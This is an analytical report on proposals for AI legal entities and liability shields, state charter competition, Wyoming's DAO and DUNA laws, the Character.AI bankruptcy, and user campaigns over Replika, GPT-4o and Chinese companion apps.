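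The claim about deterrence is too strong. Suppose no amount of testing could make the chemical scheduler safer. An owner who had to pay the full $5 million a year would still stop running a system that earned $3 million, so liability would prevent the accident by ending the activity. Liability would also compensate the victims, which matters to them even if it deters no one.

### Does it shield the people behind it?

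Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known version of this charge in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), when the European Parliament's "electronic person" was in the news. They warned that people could use AI persons to avoid their own liabilities, and that an AI person might violate someone's rights and nobody could hold it to account. One of their examples was the International Tin Council, which governments set up to steady the price of tin. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and the English courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments.

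Arbel and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by listing ways to hold the humans behind an A-corp liable. Courts can already disregard a company's separate existence, which lawyers call piercing the veil, if the owners gave it too little money, mixed its money with their own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing would be personally liable. So would anyone who negligently created a harmful AI system, even if the system did its damage through an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues want courts to apply these rules aggressively, and they would accept unlimited liability for owners if the rules proved inadequate in practice.

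How reassuring this is depends on how often courts pierce the corporate veil. In a 1991 survey of about 1,600 reported American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that judges did so in about 40%. The survey doesn't cover victims who never sued because the company had no money.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that the A-corp proposal cites, shows how an owner can gain by splitting a business into several companies. William Carlton had a stake in ten companies, each with two taxis and $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. After one of the taxis hit a pedestrian, New York's highest court refused to make Carlton pay merely because each company had so little. It added that if the minimum was too low, raising it was up to the legislature. Someone could split a fleet of AI agents in the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each A-corp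 to discourage this, which seems right only if the law requires substantial funding for each one, rather than just a form and a small fee.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms would be useful mostly for crime, and might move to whichever jurisdiction asked least of them. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could insist on their own rules as a condition of access to American markets or to computing power. (Competition among governments to attract new entities is a subject of its own.)

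So Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are right about an AI entity that has little money and no one else to hold responsible, but largely wrong about one with full insurance or a solvent developer that remains liable. The A-corp falls in between because it has identifiable human owners, while the proposal sets no minimum for the money it must hold.

The A-corp would also protect its owner more than the developer. The owner could be a haulage firm or a dentist who rents the model from the company that built it. The limit on liability would protect that owner, while the developer would remain liable for negligent design. Developers would still benefit indirectly, since customers who are less afraid of being sued will probably buy more AI services. If a lobby for A-corps ever formed, many of its members might be ordinary businesses that used them.

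### What fuller status would cost a developer

A developer's interest in legal status drops off sharply once the status includes protection for the AI system's own sake. Such protection could take away:

- Ownership of the model. A company can license, sell or borrow against a model because it owns it. If the model belonged to itself, the company would at best have a contract with it.
- Freedom to alter or delete it. Developers retrain models to fix faults, and retire old ones to free up chips for new ones. A right not to be changed would interfere with the first, and a right to go on running would make the second expensive. Merely storing an old model is cheap by comparison, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.
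- Its unpaid work. A model that answers millions of questions a day receives no wages. If it could refuse work or charge for it, the developer would have a new cost and, in effect, a new supplier to bargain with.

Suppose the chemical scheduler brings in $60 million a year. A shield saves its developer at most $4.8 million. If fuller status entitled the system to a tenth of the revenue, the developer would pay $6 million and be worse off than with no status at all. The developer would therefore lobby for the shield and then against fuller status. This is one reason developers and AI rights advocates may be awkward allies.

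A developer that is not allowed to retrain a model can argue that it should not pay for what the model does. Fuller legal status for the model might reduce the developer's liability further. If the system earned little and could do enormous damage, the developer might find it attractive to give up control in exchange for lower liability, but it is hard to see why a legislature would agree to this.

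### What developers have asked for

The main American liability proposals of 2025 and 2026 leave the developer as the defendant and reduce what it has to pay. This suggests that developers do not see AI entities as valuable protection from liability, since one would expect them to ask for such entities if they did.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI supported Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which would have limited the liability of developers of the most advanced models for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage. A developer that had published its safety plans and reports would have been liable only if it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, not through ordinary carelessness. Anthropic opposed the bill, so developers do not always want the same thing.

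US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil claims over errors their systems made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers used them, if the developers published certain information about the model. The professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. A California proposal, Senate Bill 813, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. Fathom, a non-profit, promoted the California bill, but it stalled.

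A direct limit on liability is a better deal for a developer than an AI entity. For example, a 0.1% yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster caused by carelessness has an expected cost of $2 million a year. An AI entity with $20 million would reduce the developer's expected payment to $20,000, but someone has to put up the $20 million, register the entity and perhaps insure it. The Illinois bill would have reduced the payment to zero in exchange for some documents. It also would not have affected the developer's ownership of the model or raised the question of whether the model had rights.

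The trade associations that opposed California's AB 316 wanted defendants to be able to defeat claims by arguing that an AI system had acted autonomously. Although that argument sounds closer to personhood, an AI system that could pay the claims itself would have been of no particular use to them.

This evidence is limited because companies do much of their lobbying in private, and proposals for AI entities have been so rare that most developers have never had to take a position on one. If direct limits on liability keep failing, developers could turn to AI entities as a second choice. So far, though, developers' actions have given little support to the theory that they will push for liability-bearing AI entities.

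### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Some states have already given machines a legal role once reserved for people. Florida's traffic code treats an automated driving system, when switched on, as the car's operator, even if nobody is inside. In 2017, Texas instead made the owner of the driving system the operator for the purpose of applying traffic law.

The Florida rule lets a car drive legally without a human driver, which is what the industry needed. It does not make the software a legal person in any useful sense, since the software has no money and cannot appear in court. Florida also requires networks of driverless taxis to carry at least $1 million of liability cover, so a victim has someone to claim from. It protects a car's original manufacturer from claims over defects that another company introduced when it converted the car to drive itself. AI developers have since sought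 this kind of direct limit on liability.

Making a company answerable for an AI system can close an enforcement gap without giving the system legal standing. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send a notice of non-compliance to the manufacturer.

The laws on delivery robots use even stronger language. Florida gives a delivery robot on a pavement all the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must give way to human pedestrians. Pennsylvania also classed such robots as pedestrians in 2020. Virginia passed the first state law of this kind in 2017, after the bill's sponsors worked with Starship Technologies, which makes delivery robots.

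A robot's "right" to use a crossing is permission for its owner to send it across. If someone kicks the robot over, the owner, not the robot, has a claim for damaged property. Florida requires the owner to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance, which is probably plenty for a bruised ankle but far too little for a child's serious head injury.

In both industries, companies obtained the capacity to operate, and legislatures made sure victims could still sue a human or a company. The machines can also do only limited harm at a time. A driverless taxi may kill several people, but it is unlikely to cause $500 million of damage in one accident, so compulsory insurance is affordable and a developer gains less from a judgment-proof operator. Neither would be true of an AI system that ran a chemical plant or traded in financial markets.

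### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, recently filed for bankruptcy after facing serious legal claims. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later brought claims alleging harms involving sexual content, self-harm and violence. Early in 2026, the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprinted CNN report.

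Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which allows a company to keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. A court paper quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the lack of cash partly to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

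The lawsuits appear to have worsened Character.AI's already poor finances. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* likewise reports that the company attributed its failure to high development costs.

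The accounts support this, since the company would have been losing money even if nobody had sued it. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to figures that Bot Mutiny takes from Adams's declaration. That is about $9.5 million a month, including about $7 million for computing, while revenue from all sources had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month.

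Liability changed the company's behaviour before its money ran out. After the lawsuits began, the company added warnings that directed users to mental health resources, and it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also pressing it, so the lawsuits weren't the only cause. But a company with tens of millions of dollars at stake had reason to respond, and an entity with $50,000 might not have responded.

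Anyone with an unsettled claim now has to compete with the company's other creditors. The company's bankruptcy filing put its assets at between $50 million and $100 million, and Law360 reports more than $50 million in debt. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as the law allows, so that a buyer does not take on the old lawsuits. Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. If that $20 million were split among $50 million of debts of equal rank, each creditor would get 40 cents on the dollar. If an injured family then won a $50 million award of the same rank, every creditor, including the family, would get 20 cents.

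All of this happened to an ordinary company whose chatbots had no special legal status. The families sued Google as well as Character.AI. Google had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, and it joined the settlement. A law that let victims sue only the AI entity would have ruled out the claim against Google.

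## Why do states create new legal entities, and what happens once they exist?

A single state could create an AI entity that operates across the United States, because an American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and the other states will generally recognise it. A developer or investor who wants AI entities therefore needs only one state legislature to agree. A single state could not, however, block claims against a developer nationwide.

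### What a state gains

States and countries compete to attract companies by offering favourable entity law, a practice called charter competition. Delaware is the clearest winner. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) reports that filing fees and franchise taxes, which companies pay each year to stay registered there, supplied 27% of the state's budget in 2004. For $1,000, Delaware would register a company within an hour. Small states and small countries tend to compete hardest because the same income would be a tiny share of a large country's budget.

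New companies also bring work for local lawyers and for registered agents, who accept court papers on a company's behalf. Some states want a reputation as the place where a new industry should settle. Wyoming, which has fewer than 600,000 people, has had a permanent legislative committee on blockchain since 2019. Wyoming Public Media's *Lawmakers and UW continue to push for Wyoming to lead new tech* (2025) reports that the committee met in the same week as a blockchain symposium at the state university.

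Much of the harm companies cause, on the other hand, falls outside the state that registered them. Suppose 10,000 AI entities each pay Wyoming $300 a year and together cause $1 billion of uncompensated harm, spread evenly over the American population. Wyoming has about 0.17% of that population, so its residents lose $1.7 million while the state collects $3 million, a net gain of $1.3 million for Wyoming.

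Other states can do something about this. A Californian injured by a Wyoming company can still sue it under California law. But if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay damages, the main question is whether its owners must pay instead, and Wyoming law would normally decide that.

### Companies with no people in them

LoPucki argues that charter competition could leave governments unable to control companies run by software. The argument builds on an idea from Bayern, a law professor, that an operating agreement can put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC). In the version Bayern published in 2014, the founder then resigns as the LLC's only member, or owner, leaving no people in the company.

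Bayern's example is a vending machine business run by a program. The program can't carry a machine into a railway station, but it can hire someone to do so, check that the job is done and pay them in Bitcoin.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that the statutes Bayern relied on let an LLC go without members only briefly. Bayern had already described a way around this. The founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements, makes each the sole member of the other and resigns from both. Each company then has the one member the statute requires, and neither has a human member. LoPucki thinks this probably works under the LLC law of all or nearly all American states.

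Bayern thought an ordinary corporation could not work this way because it needs a board of human directors. LoPucki tested this by filing to form BA 230 Corporation in Delaware, with a founding document that replaced the board with an LLC, and the state granted the charter. The charter is better evidence of what a filing office will accept than of what a judge would uphold, but a software-run company could do a lot of business before a judge reviewed its structure.

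### Why LoPucki thinks no single government could stop them

A software-run entity could escape a hostile law by registering in a new state or country, or by copying its program into a new company there, without moving its operations. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such entities. If an entity has a copy in each, on average one will survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for an entity that stays in one place. But governments copy each other's bans, which would lower the 65%.

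Governments would also struggle to find these entities, since most American states did not ask who owned or controlled a company. When LoPucki wrote, a bill requiring companies to identify the people behind them had been before Congress for nine years and seemed unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the outcome is still largely what LoPucki expected.

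LoPucki argues that states have little incentive to ban software-run entities. A state that did so would lose their fees, and the entities could register elsewhere and still do business within its borders. LoPucki concludes that only ending the sale of charters would solve the problem, but does not expect that to happen because the governments that sell them, privacy advocates and criminals would all resist.

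Bayern was much less worried, arguing that software can already do nearly everything an entity would allow if one person agrees to act for it. LoPucki answers that a person has a conscience, can go to prison and is hard to copy. This is a good answer if the person really makes the decisions, but it is much weaker if the person is a stranger who was paid $500 to sign some forms and has had nothing to do with the company since. The law could then punish someone but would have hardly any more control over the software.

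The step about incentives leaves out how much power a government has over companies registered elsewhere. Wyoming's first law for blockchain companies barred its secretary of state from licensing out-of-state companies of the same kind. Another state could do the same with AI entities it can recognise, and Congress could set one rule for all fifty states.

New competitors also struggle to win much business. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that hardly any state besides Delaware was seriously trying to attract public companies. Delaware's statute is easy to copy, but a rival would still lack the specialist court and decades of rulings that lawyers rely on to interpret it. A state that offers a special AI entity would have to compete with the ordinary LLC as well, which can already serve most of the same purposes if its owner cooperates. Few people may use the new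 entity unless it gives somebody more protection than an LLC does.

### How one oil company got the LLC

Wyoming has competed this way for half a century. It created the country's first LLC in 1977, as Decential's *Wyoming State Senate Minority Leader Chris Rothfuss Shares How the DUNA Bill* recounts. The law professor Susan Pace Hamill traced the idea to a single business, Hamilton Brothers Oil Company, which had used a similar entity in Panama and wanted an American version that combined limited liability with the lighter taxes of a partnership. After failing in Alaska, its advisers went to Wyoming.

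For about its first ten years, the LLC was nearly useless because nobody could be sure how the federal government would tax it. Only Wyoming and Florida had adopted it before 1988, when the Internal Revenue Service ruled that a Wyoming LLC could be taxed as a partnership. Other states then rushed to pass LLC laws. By the late 1990s every state had one, and none has since abolished the LLC.

One company with a specific problem was enough to start the LLC, which fits Olson's account of small groups with large stakes. But the federal tax ruling did far more to spread the LLC than Wyoming's head start did. Once every state offered LLCs, businesses had little reason to go to Wyoming to form one.

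### The DAO law of 2021 and its correction

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through rules and votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Its rules are smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. For example, a smart contract might pay a designer as soon as most members have voted for the payment. DAOs often began without registering as a legal entity, so an American court could treat their members as partners, each of whom may have to pay all of the group's debts.

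The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) let a DAO register as a special kind of LLC. Its founders could make it "algorithmically managed", which gave management to the smart contract unless they provided otherwise. The DAO needed at least one member, but the act did not require that member to be human, so it came close to making Bayern's software-run company a standard legal form. Legislative staff had raised a related question in a working draft of the bill (Wyoming Legislature, 2020), asking whether a company could hold a membership interest in such a DAO.

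This lasted less than a year. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) gave management to the members, either alone or together with smart contracts. It also provided for dissolving any DAO that was "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", and let any interested party ask a court to enforce this. A Democrat and a Republican helped introduce the bill after a committee hearing, according to Government Technology. Counsel Stack's *Wyoming § 17-31-114* still included the human-control condition in May 2026.

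The 2022 amendment counts against the view that legal status, once granted, can only expand. Wyoming was competing for blockchain business, yet it withdrew the feature most relevant to AI and kept the rest. This also counts against LoPucki's view, since he expected competition to prevent such reversals. But the condition applies only to companies that register as DAOs, so someone who wanted to put software in charge of a company could form an ordinary Wyoming LLC and try Bayern's technique.

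The DAO law attracted a modest amount of business. The Block's *Wyoming lawmakers propose letting DAOs officially register in the state* had described demand as unclear. By May 2025 the state had 472 active DAOs, according to the minutes of a blockchain committee meeting (Wyoming Legislative Service Office, *Summary of Proceedings*, 2025). If each had paid $100 to register, the state would have earned only $47,200.

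Wyoming's "sandbox", which the state created in 2019 to exempt new financial products from certain rules, did worse. The secretary of state told the same meeting that nobody had applied to it. Matt Kaufman, the governor's liaison to the committee, suggested updating it and pointed out that other states had broader ones. An entity law can therefore come up for expansion even if it has created no constituency, because officials want their state to keep up with others.

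### An investor's model law

Many DAOs did not want to become LLCs. Some had thousands of members who joined and left by buying and selling digital tokens and preferred not to give their names. In 2024 Wyoming offered them another form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA.

The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) requires an association of this kind, called a DUNA, to have at least 100 members. A DUNA can own property, make contracts and appear in court, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they belong to it. It does not have to register with the state or keep a list of members. It may run a profitable business but may not pay dividends, although it can pay members reasonable compensation for their work, including for voting. If it chooses to name an agent to receive court papers, the filing fee is only $5, so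 Wyoming clearly did not create the DUNA to raise money from fees.

The main advocate was a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *The DUNA* (a16z crypto, 2024) reports that the new law incorporates many provisions of a model act that a16z crypto had proposed. A staff note on an early draft, *Unincorporated nonprofit DAO's* (Wyoming Legislature, 2023), records that the language came from outside the legislature's drafting office but does not name the author. In *CCI Support Letter WY SF 50* (2024), the Crypto Council for Innovation, a trade group, also urged legislators to pass the bill. According to CoinGeek, the bill passed the Senate 23 to 7 and the House 50 to 10.

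The firm then sought users for the new form. It promised to propose the DUNA to the DAOs it belonged to, help companies it had invested in to adopt it and, where appropriate, make adoption a condition of future investment. The firm supported the law before it existed, helped to shape it and then recruited people who would depend on it, whereas in the usual account of policy feedback a law comes first and gradually creates its supporters. If Wyoming widens the DUNA in ten years, a16z crypto's money may be a bigger cause than the law's existence.

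By spring 2026 three states had a DUNA law. One was Alabama, where the legislature sent the bill, *SB277* (2026), to a committee on fiscal responsibility and economic development. The industry has also appealed to the federal government, much as the LLC's backers once had to. CryptoSlate's *Uniswap Foundation leads coalition urging Treasury Secretary Bessent to clarify legal framework* reports that in September 2025 the Uniswap Foundation, which supports a large crypto-trading network, led 18 organisations in asking the Treasury to recognise the DUNA.

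### What Nouns DAO asked for

Nouns DAO, an early adopter, auctions a piece of digital art, called a Noun, every day and puts the money into a common treasury. Each Noun carries one vote on how to spend the treasury. Members voted in early 2024 to become a DUNA, and on 8 May 2025, ten months after the act took effect, the DAO wrote to the blockchain committee to ask for changes. Its *Public Comment on Amendments to the Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association (DUNA)* (2025) contains four requests.

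Nouns wanted the option of registering with the state because Mercury Bank had turned down the DAO's application for an account, saying it couldn't verify that the DUNA existed. Registration would also make it easier to get lawsuits against individual members dismissed early. Nouns also asked for a clearer description of what administrators do, partly to help DAOs argue that their tokens are not securities, and for explicit permission to set up committees.

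In its last request, Nouns asked that the statute permit AI agents in a DUNA's administration and governance, provided that human members could override them or take away their authority. Nouns had launched an experimental AI agent called GoverNoun to take part in its own governance.

Wyoming amended the statute the following year, in the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026). Set beside the letter, the amendments look like this:

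| What Nouns DAO requested | What the 2026 act changed |
|---|---|
| Optional registration with the secretary of state | Nothing |
| A clearer role for administrators | The definition now covers people "whether or not a member" |
| Explicit permission for committees | Nothing |
| Permission for AI agents, with a human override | Nothing |

Most of the act clarifies wording, replacing loose references to "the association" and adding a definition of a distributed ledger protocol. It also requires a DUNA that is winding up to distribute its assets in accordance with federal law. The summary in the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Unincorporated nonprofit associations-amendments* mentions the automatic conversion of a DUNA with fewer than 100 members into an ordinary nonprofit association, but the 2024 act already provided for that. The amendments clarified the status but gave DUNAs no important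 new powers.

The amendments also match much more closely the requests of David Kerr, of a firm called Cowrie, who asked at the committee's meeting on 14 May 2025 for changes to the rules on conversion and to the definitions. Kerr had co-written a16z crypto's announcement of the DUNA, as cryptonewz (2024) reports. The committee put Kerr and Kaufman in a working group to review possible amendments, which any committee member could join. It filed the letter from Nouns as an appendix. The amendments are therefore poor evidence that the holders of a new status can get it widened, and rather better evidence that taking part in the committee's work helps people get the changes they want.

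Legislators did not necessarily reject the idea by leaving out AI. They may have thought it unnecessary, because the 2024 act already lets a DUNA govern itself wholly or partly through smart contracts and does not forbid members from using an AI agent to draft proposals. But an AI agent could not itself be an administrator. The act reserves that role for a "person", and its definition covers human beings, companies and governments but does not mention software.

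A better example of holders trying to loosen their own rules came up the next day. Wyoming requires its special banks for digital assets to keep a 2% contingency account. Kaufman recommended abolishing the requirement as burdensome and redundant. The state's banking commissioner agreed that it did little for safety and reported that all four existing banks considered it a competitive disadvantage. Four banks with the same complaint can organise far more easily than the scattered holders of several hundred Nouns.

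The requests have continued. In a letter setting out its plans for the year, the committee listed DAOs and DUNAs for another review that might "clarify existing provisions" (Wyoming Legislature, 2026). That June, Moeller and Zhou (2026), the organisers of American CryptoFed DAO, renewed a 2023 request for legislation based on a court ruling that some token sales are not sales of securities. Their DAO was converting to a DUNA while fighting the secretary of state in the Wyoming Supreme Court.

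### Who would lobby for an AI entity?

If AI entities had human owners, as A-corps would, those owners would probably behave much like Nouns DAO. When banks refused them accounts and courts were unsure who could be sued, they would ask the legislature to fix these problems. The fixes would make the entity more useful to its owners but would not protect an AI system for its own sake. The override that Nouns proposed, for example, would have kept the software under human control.

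An entity with no human members would be in a very different position from a DAO, whose members can vote, give money to candidates and attend a hearing in Jackson. Those members wanted legal status mainly to protect their personal savings from lawsuits. Wyoming kept that protection when it ended purely algorithmic management in 2022, so most members had little reason to object, and a smart contract had no ability to. A software-run company with money might hire a lobbyist, but the legislature could forbid such companies before any existed.

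AI companies could, however, build a human constituency faster than a16z crypto did. Suppose a developer with a million business customers helped write an AI entity law in one small state, then offered a 10% discount to customers who ran their AI agents through the new type of entity. If one in twenty accepted, 50,000 businesses would have contracts, bank accounts and insurance tied to the law within a year or two. Most would have taken the discount without thinking about AI personhood, but they would still have a reason to write to their legislators if the law faced repeal.

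## What do people attached to AI companions ask for when they organise?

When people who use an AI system as a friend, partner or confidant have organised, most have wanted their companion back or better treatment as customers. Legal rights for the AI have been at most a minor theme. In 2023 users of the companion app Replika protested when the company removed erotic roleplay. In 2025 and 2026 ChatGPT users campaigned to keep a model called GPT-4o, and in July 2026 users in China fought the removal of companions they had built themselves.

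### Replika, 2023

Replika is an American app that gives each user a chatbot companion, and about half of its users treat theirs as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its yearly revenue. It tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak on Reddit, where moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*).

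De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023 and compared those from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning a mental health problem rose from 4 to 63, and those mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. They found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update.

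The refund figure suggests that many users thought of themselves as customers as well as bereaved partners. It doesn't show that money mattered more to them than grief, because a word search easily finds "refund" but misses many ways of describing distress. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classed as sad and found that 40 linked the sadness to losing the companion altogether.

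The team also ran an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, because comparing posts before and after an event can't prove what caused the change. Users who imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 on average, or 39 if the company also let them go back to the old version. For an update that changed nothing, the ratings were 8 without that option and 16 with it. An offer to restore the companion therefore seems to remove some of the grief, but far from all of it. Reactions to a real loss might differ.

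The company gave in after seven weeks. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back. She wrote that the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". A day later, she said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched, according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). That share might have grown later, and many eligible users may never have wanted the feature. Still, a fairly small group seems to have cared enough to make the company reverse a decision that applied to everyone.

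### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o was never sold mainly as a companion, and people used it for work as well as comfort. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models from the app. According to release notes quoted by Willison (2025), old conversations would switch automatically to the closest GPT-5 equivalent.

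The backlash was so strong that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in less than 24 hours, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). In September the company confirmed that it might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. By then more than 20,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model, and Change.org's topic page, *4o*, later showed 23,689 supporters.

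*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined the first wave of protest through 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts, which came from only 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by calling the model a friend or mourning its "soul". About 13% expressed practical dependence, as when one person described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business. Both figures include the 6% of posts that expressed attachment and dependence together.

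Lai also suspected that private grief had turned into collective protest because people had lost a choice. To test this, Lai searched each post for words about losing a choice and for words about rights. Among the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Language about grief and friendship was not similarly more common in those posts.

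The users wanted rights for themselves. They wanted to choose their model, to give or refuse consent to changes, and to have a say in how OpenAI ran the service. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," which people can agree with without believing that GPT-4o has interests of its own.

The 51.6% amounts to 16 posts, and a few prolific accounts could have written many of them. People who complain of being forced into something are likely to talk about choice anyway. For these reasons, Lai treats the result as suggestive. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as proof that users are twice as likely to join the resistance when a company violates their agency. But Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already using the campaign's hashtag, so the study can't show what makes someone join.

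Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu sorted the posts with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. Of these posts, 27,560 contained at least one explicit demand or objection, and many contained several.

| What the post called for | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or accept responsibility | 46% |
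| GPT-4o to stay or return | 42% |
| An end to rerouting and other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to portrayals of users as addicted or deluded | 13% |
| Rights and welfare, whether of humans, users or AI | 12% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, including release of the model | 4% |
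| Refunds or other compensation | 1% |

At most 12% of the demands concerned the AI's own interests. The true share is probably well below that, because Wu's rights and welfare category also includes claims about human rights, digital sovereignty and respect for human relationships with AI. Wu has not yet tested how reliably the model sorted the demands, so small differences between rows mean little.

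Attachment and consumer demands often went together. For example, someone who loves a chatbot may ask for a longer notice period. Trust and a continuing relationship were the most common reason people gave for keeping the model, appearing in 37% of the posts that gave a reason.

The campaign's formal documents are also about what OpenAI owed its users. In its press release, issued three days before the retirement, the campaign demanded restored access, a signed apology and the release of the model's weights (the numbers that someone with enough computing power would need to run it independently). It asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers, and it threatened mass subscription cancellations. It described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid for disabled users and as a public utility.

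In May, three months after its campaign failed, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a more modest proposal. Users would pay an extra subscription for a frozen copy of GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control costs. Supporters had also prepared a survey of 645 people for the justice departments of California and Delaware. They wrote that OpenAI had never replied.

### China, July 2026

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction. The rules forbid services that induce emotional dependence and bar companies from offering minors virtual partners or relatives. On 15 July, when the rules took effect, two of the country's main chatbot apps scrapped the feature that let users build their own characters. Alibaba's Qwen shut it down at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave users until 15 October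 to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Doubao alone hosted more than 8 million characters in May 2024, though many of these would not have been companions.

*我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), a 2026 feature from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that users filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer websites and that some sued. How far the lawsuits got is hard to know, because users were also copying unverified news about them between comment threads. Other users gave the replacement apps bad reviews, and one man sent 500 grams of cow dung to the address of a platform's founder. By mid-August the platforms had not responded publicly.

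Many of these users publicly denied being attached to their companions and said they were defending their "digital intellectual property". This was partly a tactic to seem rational and win support from people who found AI romance ridiculous. Some were also ashamed because friends and family had scorned them. And because the new rules were aimed at emotional dependence, users who said they loved their companions would have given the regulator a reason to keep the rules.

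The property argument has some merit. One woman spent three days adjusting her companion's personality, choice of words and tone of voice, and she might have a claim to what she wrote. But owning a character description probably wouldn't oblige ByteDance to run it. Many companions were copies of video game characters, and the games' publishers probably have a better claim to those than the users do.

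An intellectual property claim is also close to the opposite of a claim to personhood. It treats the companion as the user's property, which the platform has taken away. If courts accepted it, they would strengthen the user's control over the AI without giving the AI any rights.

### Why people protest when they cannot leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. If a café starts burning its coffee, most customers will go next door without complaining, but if it is the only café in town, some will complain to the manager.

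It is difficult to move an AI companion to another company's service. Users may be able to copy the chat history and a description of the character, but the company keeps the model that wrote the replies. Lai uses Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice to explain why the GPT-4o protest contained so few stories of people moving to another service. Many users thought that their companion could not exist apart from the model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion called Rui. Since these users did not think they could take their companions elsewhere, they could only put pressure on OpenAI.

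Users' beliefs about a companion matter as well as what the software allows. Lai describes Jaime Banks's earlier research on the closure of the Soulmate app. Some users thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data, and tried to recreate it elsewhere. Others thought it belonged to the app and mourned it as dead.

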